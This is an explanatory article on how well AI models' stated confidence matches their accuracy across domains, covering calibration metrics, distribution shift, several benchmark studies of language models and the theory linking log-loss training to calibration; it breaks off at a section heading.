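# Keeping an AI Model's Confidence Reliable Across Domains: Broad Training Data, Domain Fine-Tuning and External Monitors

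## What calibrated confidence is and how a change of domain breaks it

A machine-learning model can usually report its confidence in each answer, meaning its estimated probability that the answer is right. People use this number to decide which answers to accept and which to check. For example, a hospital might let software file the X-ray reports that have 99% confidence and have a radiologist read the rest. This is safe only if about 99% of the filed reports are correct. A domain is a kind of input that shares subject, format and difficulty. A language model may answer questions on tax law, chemistry and Portuguese grammar, and the share of its 99%-confidence answers that are right may differ between these domains.

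### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is *calibrated* when it agrees with accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Write $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer and $Y$ for the correct one, and the condition is

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

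A model that is right on 65% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence is overconfident, and one that is right on 95% of them is underconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a follow-up from 2021, found that some newer model families were both accurate and well calibrated, so neural networks are not inherently overconfident.

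No finite test can check the condition at every value of $p$. Evaluators therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence (0.7 to 0.8, 0.8 to 0.9 and so on) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A plot of the one against the other is a *reliability diagram*, on which a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

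$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

An answer given with 0.8 confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both measures.

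*Discrimination*, unlike calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because only the order of the confidences matters, halving all of them would ruin calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

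A model can have either property without the other. Suppose it gets 80% of its answers right and gives all of them a confidence of 0.8. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help anyone find the answers that need checking. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) points out that random guessing, with predictions drawn uniformly over the classes, also has an ECE near 0 on a balanced test set. Now suppose a model is right half the time and gives 0.95 to every right answer and 0.85 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.9 would catch every mistake. But its ECE is 0.45, mostly because the answers it gives 0.85 are all wrong.

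Real systems show milder versions of this. Sarfati and colleagues took a language model specialised in forecasting news events and compared the confidence it stated with one they read from its internal state. The two ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756, so AUROC alone would not have shown that the stated confidence was less well calibrated. Its ECE was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the internal one. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%.

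### Four ways to get a confidence from a language model

An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, and that probability serves as its confidence. A language model outputs text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and there are several ways to measure its confidence.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which are one answer, but the model spreads its probability over all three strings. One workaround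 is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the label that stands for "true". *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) includes this method in its comparison.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this method to work by Lin and colleagues in 2022. It takes almost no extra computation and needs no access to the model's internals. But the model generates the number as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-style models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when given a bare request for their confidence, state a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

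Measuring agreement among repeated samples takes more computing. The evaluator puts the same question to the model, say, 20 times, and the share of samples that agree on an answer is the model's *output consistency*. For open questions, the evaluator needs a way to decide which answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues have a second language model reduce each response to a short canonical form before they count. A model can repeat the same mistake 20 times, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) mentions attempts to get around this by checking agreement between different models. Output consistency also depends on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature on their forecaster, output consistency fell from 66% to 30% while accuracy stayed at about 37%.

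The last source is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally while producing an answer). To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations and train the classifier to predict which of the model's answers were right, without changing the model itself. This requires access to the model's internals and labelled answers, but a probe can find information that the model's stated confidence leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same items where the stated confidence of small models was close to chance. A probe's design can also affect its calibration. Sarfati and colleagues tried several ways of combining activations across a text, and two of them discriminated about equally well, although one was persistently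 overconfident.

None of the four is guaranteed to be calibrated. Any calibration they have was measured on particular questions and may not hold on others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, before any remedy, a score combining repeated samples with stated numbers had an ECE of 17.6 percentage points on the in-distribution tests and 30.5 points on the out-of-distribution ones.

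### What can change between domains

The joint distribution of the input $x$ and the correct output $y$ can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the same labels still apply.

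In *label shift*, the frequency of the outcomes $p(y)$ changes, but the features that accompany each outcome stay the same. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives heart attacks as an example. They are more common among patients referred to a cardiac centre for chest pain than among those who see a GP about it, but a heart attack produces the same symptoms in both groups.

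*Concept shift* changes $p(y \mid x)$. For example, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) describes the extreme case, a yes/no task in which the probabilities of the two labels swap. The inputs stay the same, so inspecting them cannot reveal the change.

These shifts harm confidence in different ways. Van Amsterdam argues that calibration depends on the distribution of the outcome given the input, while discrimination depends on the distribution of the input given the outcome. Under covariate shift, a perfectly calibrated model therefore stays calibrated while its discrimination, measured by AUROC, changes. Under label shift, its discrimination stays the same while its calibration changes. He tested this on 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular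 prediction models. Models that predict a future event, where covariate shift is the natural assumption, did vary more in discrimination than diagnostic models, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, so the evidence for this difference is weak.

The result that calibration survives covariate shift holds when the confidence matches the chance of being right at every input. A good ECE does not establish this, because the ECE averages over all inputs that received similar confidence. Van Amsterdam notes that if a model's error depends on the input, its average calibration will generally change under the shift too.

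An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the data used to train or calibrate the model, and researchers distinguish near from far OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. For a classifier of these classes, photographs of apples or bottles are near OOD, while digits, textures and scenery are far OOD. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) explains that near inputs are harder to detect because they tend to share the style and much of the content of the familiar ones. The line between near and far is partly a convention. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clean way to sort images by meaning, so they classed a dataset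 as near OOD if existing detectors did badly on it. They also count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is one of the classes, even though the classifier's confidence on such photographs may be badly calibrated.

For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes a change of background, such as the move from IMDB reviews to GoodReads reviews, from the appearance of classes absent from the model's training data. If someone has checked a language model's confidence on American contract law, English contract law would be a near domain and medieval poetry a far one. The near domain is probably riskier for a user, because nothing about the question looks odd.

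### Two domains at 80% confidence

Suppose a model answers 1,000 clinical questions and 1,000 contract questions, all with 80% confidence. It gets 95% of the clinical questions right and 65% of the contract questions.

| | Questions | Right | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 1,000 | 950 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Contracts | 1,000 | 650 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
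| Pooled | 2,000 | 1,600 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |

All 2,000 answers fall in one bin, 1,600 of them are right, and the pooled ECE is 0. Within each domain the ECE is 0.15, but the errors cancel when the domains are pooled because the model is underconfident on medicine and overconfident on contracts.

The cancellation holds only at this mix. If a share $w$ of the questions is clinical, the ECE is $0.30 \times |w - 0.5|$. When a law firm sends 90% contract questions, the model gets 68% of the answers right at 80% confidence. Its ECE is then 0.12, though it had an ECE of 0 on its test. Only the proportions of the two domains have changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* lists this case separately as sub-population shift.

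If the model had assigned a confidence of 0.95 to the clinical answers and 0.65 to the contract answers, the pooled ECE would still be 0, but the Brier score would drop from 0.16 to about 0.14 and the pooled AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.73. All of that gain would come from distinguishing the two domains, because confidence would still be constant within each domain, with an AUROC of 0.5.

Cancelling errors also occur in actual models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for them without giving their method domain labels. For each question they subtracted the confidence from the outcome, learned a map that puts questions with similar errors close together, and averaged the errors over neighbours. They tested 12 base models (language models after pretraining on broad text and before any later training) on four benchmarks, for 48 pairs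 in all. In 18 pairs the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 above the overall figure, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. Some other pairs were overconfident almost everywhere, so their pooled figures hide little. The contrast is sharper for a program that predicts from an AI agent's early steps whether the agent will succeed. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) found pooled gaps of 0.017 and 0.042 on the program's two outputs after a correction for base rates, and a gap of 0.142 in the worst single cell of the breakdown.

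Measuring each domain separately can exaggerate calibration error when samples are small. The ECE takes absolute values, so random noise can only push it up from zero. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 20 questions at 80% confidence will show an average ECE of about 0.07, compared with about 0.007 for 2,000 questions. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries of prediction models* (2026) warns that raw comparisons between groups therefore mix up differences in calibration with differences in sample size. One safeguard is to keep the sign of the error and report an interval around it. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) does this for groups of similar cases and flags a group only when its interval excludes zero. In the example above, with 1,000 questions per domain, an error of 0.15 is far larger than chance would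 explain.

A model's calibration is always relative to some mixture of inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the formal definition "depends crucially on the distribution", so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete without a description of the questions it applies to.

Developers can respond in three broad ways. They can train the model on more varied data, so that fewer of users' questions are new to it, in the hope that its confidence will match its accuracy on contracts as well as medicine. They can use labelled contract questions to lower its confidence from 80% to 65%, either through further training or by correcting the finished scores with a method such as temperature scaling. Or they can leave the confidence unchanged and add a separate monitor that detects when the law firm's questions no longer resemble those the 80% was based on and passes them to a person.

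## How far language models' confidence varies from domain to domain

In the invented example above, the model's confidence was off by 15 percentage points in each domain. Real models can vary more than that. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o was 14 points underconfident on reading-comprehension questions and 50 points overconfident on logic puzzles.

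### The same models on different tasks

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Each model stated the probability that its answer was right. Across all question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the results for individual sets look quite different. The table shows accuracy, then average confidence, in percent for four of the models.

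| Question set | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 97 / 92 | 97 / 92 | 98 / 93 | 98 / 83 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 93 / 79 | 99 / 83 | 94 / 87 | 98 / 76 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85 / 93 | 84 / 92 | 85 / 96 | 86 / 83 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 36 / 86 | 45 / 71 | 95 / 100 | 97 / 82 |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 52 / 76 | 52 / 96 | 52 / 61 | 52 / 54 |

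In the last row, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, and told the model they were its own. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%.

Averaged over all 11 models, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 25 points on the logic puzzles and 10 points on the true-or-false trivia. It fell short by 5 points on the science questions and 12 on reading comprehension. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that accuracy drops a lot as questions get harder while confidence drops only a little, which leaves confidence too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones.

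### LifeEval: changing the difficulty and nothing else

The sets in the table differ in subject, format and difficulty at once. To isolate difficulty, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the person's age at death. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier without changing its subject or wording.

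The test needs no individual deaths to score against, because US life tables supply the true probability. For a guess $\hat{y}$, a radius $r$, a sex $s$ and a minimum age $a$, it is

$$p(\hat{y}, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=\hat{y}-r}^{\hat{y}+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} \bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr)$$

Here $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who has reached age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that someone aged $a$ lives to age $i$. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest probability any guess could reach.

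The models were overconfident when the radius was one year, stating 34.2% confidence on average when the true probability was 9.6%, and underconfident when it was 20 years, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Ten of the 11 models guessed right at least 53% of the time, close to the best possible rate of 56.8%, so the errors were almost entirely in their confidence.

Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty, and found that this varied a lot between models. A slope near 1 means that the model's stated confidence hardly changes with difficulty, and a slope near 0 means that it follows difficulty closely. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models.

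Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables, which are public. An automated check found strong signs of specific memorised values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But it found such signs in only one of the 751 responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had a slope of 0.18 and an ECE of 0.04. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only the responses with no sign of memorised values.

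LifeEval shows that difficulty alone can change a model from overconfident to underconfident. GPT-4o and o3 stated similar confidence on the same logic puzzles, 86% and 82%, but GPT-4o solved 36% of them and o3 solved 97%, so the puzzles' subject doesn't make a model overconfident by itself.

Difficulty does not explain all of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 was about equally accurate on the logic puzzles and the reading questions (95% and 94%), yet its average confidence was almost 100% on the puzzles and 87% on the reading. All 11 models stated less confidence on reading than on science questions, including four that were more accurate on reading. The kind of task also matters. The cause could be the subject, but it could just as well be the format, since the reading questions come with a passage and ask for an interpretation. None of these question sets varies the subject while keeping both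 format and difficulty fixed.

### Six professional domains in AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested whether models decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. Their benchmark has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). The Omniscience Index subtracts a point for each wrong answer:

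$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) had the highest accuracy, 39% each, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. That means Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the highest index score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, attributed the lead of Anthropic, Claude's developer, to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and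 xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

Scores have risen sharply since then, even though Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy. In early November 2026, the top three indexes were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its index was not among the top three. By the formulas above, it must have answered at most about half of the questions correctly and declined, or only partly answered, most of the rest.

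A hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't compare stated probabilities with outcomes. It depends on how sure a model has to be before it answers. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model with a 60% chance of being right on each of 400 questions and a 10% chance on each of another 600. If it answers all 1,000, it gets 300 right and 700 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it answers only the first 400, it gets 240 right and 160 wrong. Its hallucination rate drops to 21% (160 of the 760 questions it didn't answer correctly), although its calibration hasn't changed.

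The second policy also scores better on the index, 8 compared with −40. An answer with probability $P$ of being right adds $P - (1 - P) = 2P - 1$ points on average, so answering raises the expected score only when $P$ is above 50%. The prompt does not mention the penalty for wrong answers, so two equally well-calibrated models could use different confidence cut-offs for answering. Jackson and colleagues use the term "knowledge calibration", but their rates depend on both a model's ability to identify gaps in its knowledge and its tendency to guess.

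The ranking of models depends on the domain. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, was seventh in science but sixteenth overall. The published chart colours each score relative to other models in the same domain, so it doesn't show whether a given model is more reliable on law than on health. A model's change in rank between domains could reflect differences in knowledge, willingness to guess, or both.

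### Specialist medical questions

*AA-Omniscience* records only whether a model answers. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's confidence itself, within medicine. It studies systems that look up medical literature only when the model's confidence is low, which works only if the low-confidence answers are the ones likely to be wrong. The three tests were US licensing-exam questions, health and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and ten-option specialist questions from MedXpertQA.

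For the main model, Qwen2.5-32B, confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. For the five newer models, the only measure available was the confidence each model stated. The table gives accuracy in percent and the AUROC of the confidence.

| Model | Licensing exam | Health and biology | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.2 / 0.781 | 80.8 / 0.891 | 14.8 / 0.506 |
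| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5 / 0.869 | 93.5 / 0.649 | 57.5 / 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0 / 0.842 | 93.0 / 0.627 | 45.0 / 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0 / 0.815 | 88.0 / 0.674 | 31.0 / 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0 / 0.542 | 90.0 / 0.485 | 41.0 / 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0 / 0.461 | 92.0 / 0.529 | 30.5 / 0.493 |

On the specialist questions, Qwen2.5-32B's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Retrieval also helped most on these questions. Using it for every question raised accuracy by 11.2 points, from 14.8% to 26.0%, compared with 2.4 points on the licensing exam. She et al. describe the high AUROCs on the easier tests as good calibration, but an AUROC doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low.

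They also compared five confidence signals from Qwen2.5-32B on 200 of the specialist questions. Output consistency over five samples had an AUROC of 0.522. The other four (the top option's probability, the gap between the top two, the entropy of the option probabilities and a stated rating from 1 to 5) were all close to 0.39. The evidence suggests that these four signals are close to chance rather than worse than chance, although an AUROC of 0.39 means that higher confidence tended to go with wrong answers in this sample. A sample of this size contains only about 30 right answers, so the standard error is about 0.06, and on the full 500 questions the gap between the top two options had an AUROC of 0.506.

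Low accuracy explains part of this failure. A model that guesses among ten options is right 10% of the time. If Qwen2.5-32B knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, its 14.8% accuracy would mean that it knew about 5% of the answers and got the other correct ones by luck. No confidence signal can predict which random guesses will be right, so even an ideal one would reach an AUROC of only about 0.68. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.7-Plus got 57.5% of the specialist questions right and its AUROC was still only 0.614.

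It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from the move to specialist questions. Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were already near chance on the licensing exam. For Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5, AUROC fell by 0.14 to 0.22 between the licensing exam and the health and biology questions, although accuracy was almost the same on both. This would suggest that content or format caused the drop. But each of these results rests on 200 questions with at most 26 wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-32B changed in the opposite direction. The specialist test differs from the licensing exam in subject matter, difficulty and number of options, and the study can't separate their effects.

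### Miscalibrated regions that no label marks

All of these comparisons start from categories that someone drew up beforehand. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, whose search for cancelling errors came up in the previous section, let the errors themselves define the groups. Their target is the average error at each input $x$,

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

where $f(X)$ is the confidence and $Y$ the outcome. A negative value means overconfidence. One question gives only a single noisy error, so the estimate is a weighted average over its neighbours:

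$$\hat{\delta}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(y_i - f_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

The weight $K$ is larger the closer two questions lie on the learned map. A small network makes the map by assigning each question a position based on the language model's internal representation of it. If overconfident and underconfident cases lie side by side, their errors cancel and $\hat{\delta}$ stays near zero. Training the network to maximise the average of $\hat{\delta}^2$ therefore separates them. Taken too far, this would isolate every question, and each $\hat{\delta}$ would reflect the noise in a single question, so a penalty applies when a question has too few neighbours. The researchers then measured calibration in the resulting regions on held-out questions.

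The regions did not follow the benchmarks' existing labels. HH-RLHF, a benchmark of paired chatbot responses with a human preference for one of each pair, has a "helpful" and a "harmless" part. For the model Qwen3-8B, neither part showed the opposing errors that the learned regions did. The evidence on subjects comes only from visually inspecting plots of the same model's results on MMLU-Pro. Most subjects were mixed within both the overconfident and the underconfident regions, although questions on the same subject still tended to cluster inside a region. The method doesn't explain what the questions in a region have in common, which could be their difficulty.

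Kobalczyk and van der Schaar checked six of their 48 model–benchmark pairs for false discoveries. They shuffled the training and validation labels to remove any real pattern, then reran the whole search 20 times. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the worst region's calibration error exceeded the overall figure by 0.135 with the real labels and by 0.063 on average with the shuffled ones. The excess was larger with the real labels in all six pairs, and in three of them it practically disappeared with shuffled labels. But 0.063 is slightly above the 0.06 cut-off they used to count 18 pairs as having a clear gap, so some of the weaker cases among the 18 may be noise. The regions were fairly stable when the search started from different random seeds, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98.

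In several model families, the variation between regions grew with model size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that as models get larger, their confidence may come to match their accuracy on some inputs but not on others. They tested base models because later training can change calibration, and used the probabilities of the answer options as confidence. Each benchmark had about 12,000 to 193,000 questions with known answers. A law firm that checks its model on a few hundred contract questions could measure the average error for contracts, but would probably have too little data to find such regions within that domain.

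## Broad training data: what it does for confidence in new domains

The law firm in the earlier example saw 80% confidence on contract questions, but the model got only 65% of them right. One remedy is to train the model on contracts and many other kinds of text. Contract questions are then no longer new to the model, and it can learn how often its answers to them are right. Varied data can also teach a model features that carry over to new kinds of input. For example, a network that has learned to recognise dogs by their shape, from photographs taken in all kinds of daylight, may also recognise a dog at night.

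### Why minimising log loss favours calibration

Language models and most image classifiers learn by minimising *log loss*, or cross-entropy. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct output, which for a language model is the token that came next in the text. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

For a simple case, take a group of answers that all have confidence $q$, of which a share $p$ is right. Scoring the confidence as a bet on each answer being right gives an average loss of

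$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = p$. The extra loss from stating $q$ instead of $p$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For the contract questions, $p$ is 0.65 and $q$ is 0.80. The loss is 0.708 nats per question, and stating 65% would reduce it to 0.647, so the overconfidence adds about 0.061 nats. This loss and the Brier score are both *proper*, meaning that stating the true probability minimises them on average.

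Real models never reach the lowest possible loss, but a model can be calibrated with a loss well above that. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proved that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output probabilities would lower its expected loss. For example, if answers given at 0.80 confidence are right 65% of the time, replacing every 0.80 with 0.65 lowers the loss. A deep network could make this kind of correction with a few extra layers, and the researchers think a well-trained network has usually learned to do so already. They offer this as a plausible explanation of why many networks are calibrated, but do not claim to have proved it for actual training runs.

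The explanation holds only if the model is flexible enough. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, which can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. In their data, one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the true probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. The best-fitting curve cannot follow these jumps and is badly miscalibrated. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

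For a model to be well calibrated on new data, its low training loss must carry over to that data. Earlier image classifiers memorised small datasets, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on other images. With a massive dataset the two losses are nearly the same, so large models have an advantage in calibration from the quantity of data alone. Nakkiran and colleagues also point out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training as the held-out loss gets worse.

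Even when both conditions hold, the argument applies only to the mixture of inputs in the training data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states this limit in its claim that confidence should be well calibrated when the training data represent the task the model will face.

### The weak incentive in rare domains

In the earlier example, the model's 80% confidence was calibrated over equal numbers of clinical and contract questions, so remapping it to any other value would not lower the loss. If the model learned to give 95% to clinical answers and 65% to contract answers, the loss would fall by 0.094 nats per clinical question and 0.061 per contract question, or 0.077 on average. Log loss therefore rewards correct confidence within each domain, provided the model can distinguish the domains.

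Correcting the model's confidence in a domain lowers the average loss less when that domain makes up a smaller share of the data. If contracts make up 1% of the mixture, correcting the 80% to 65% lowers the average loss by only $0.01 \times 0.061 \approx 0.0006$ nats. A change that saved 0.001 nats on each of the other questions would lower it more, so a network of limited size would do better to learn that change instead. A developer who tracks only the average loss probably wouldn't notice the missing 0.0006 nats either.

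A model that gives both domains the same confidence does even worse. Suppose 99% of the questions are clinical and the model gets 95% of those right. The single confidence with the lowest loss is 94.7%, which makes the model perfectly calibrated on the mixture but about 30 points overconfident on contracts. Its average loss is still only about 0.004 nats higher than if it gave each domain its own calibrated confidence.

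This arithmetic shows that the incentive is weak, but a weak incentive need not lead to a large error. One percent of a trillion tokens is still 10 billion tokens, and the model incurs the full loss on every contract example it sees in training.

A theorem from Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, shows the same dependence on a group's size. A predictor $f$ is *multicalibrated* if its errors nearly average out within every group that a small network can pick out. In simplified form, with $c(x)$ equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside, the condition is

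$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,(y - f(x))\,]\,\bigr| \le \gamma$$

If the group makes up a share $w$ of the data and its average error is $e$, the left side is $w|e|$, so the condition guarantees only that $|e| \le \gamma / w$. With $\gamma = 0.0015$, the average error can be at most 0.3 percentage points in a domain that makes up half the data, but as much as 15 percentage points in one that makes up 1%.

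According to the theorem, minimising squared loss over large networks achieves this condition for all but a limited number of network sizes. The bound is $\gamma = \sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the network's loss lies above the minimum for its size. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a tighter bound but allows more exceptional sizes. Even the 15-point limit for a 1% domain would require a loss within about two millionths of the minimum. Błasiok and colleagues also warn that their result concerns what networks can represent and doesn't cover the algorithms that train them.

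### Base language models and calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues set out to explain how training a language model on tokens could also calibrate its answers. They measure confidence by output consistency, the share of sampled responses that give the same answer. If answers with 70% consistency are right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by making every wording of its most common answer slightly less likely. But it writes one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before the first token, how likely it is to end up with that answer. The theory therefore predicts calibration when the model can predict its own distribution over answers from the question alone.

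The researchers tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, included five worked examples in each prompt, and sampled 50 responses per question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and the results held on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions selected to be hard for OpenAI's models.

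Step-by-step reasoning broke this calibration on the mathematics problems, as the theory predicted, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Base models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. The researchers also trained a small add-on to output each model's distribution over answers from the question alone. The models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated.

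These results look much better than those of Michael and colleagues. The models in that study had gone through post-training, which often damages this kind of calibration, and they gave their confidence as a number. *BaseCal* (2026) describes a method for correcting a post-trained model's probabilities by adjusting them to resemble those of its base model.

However, the experiments provide little evidence about new domains. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data, so their results don't resolve the problem of rare domains. They expect the theory not to apply to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If people often repeat a falsehood online, a model can match its training text and still be confidently wrong, and adding more text of the same kind won't correct it. Good averages can also hide errors in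 base models, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed when they found miscalibrated regions using a different measure of confidence.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

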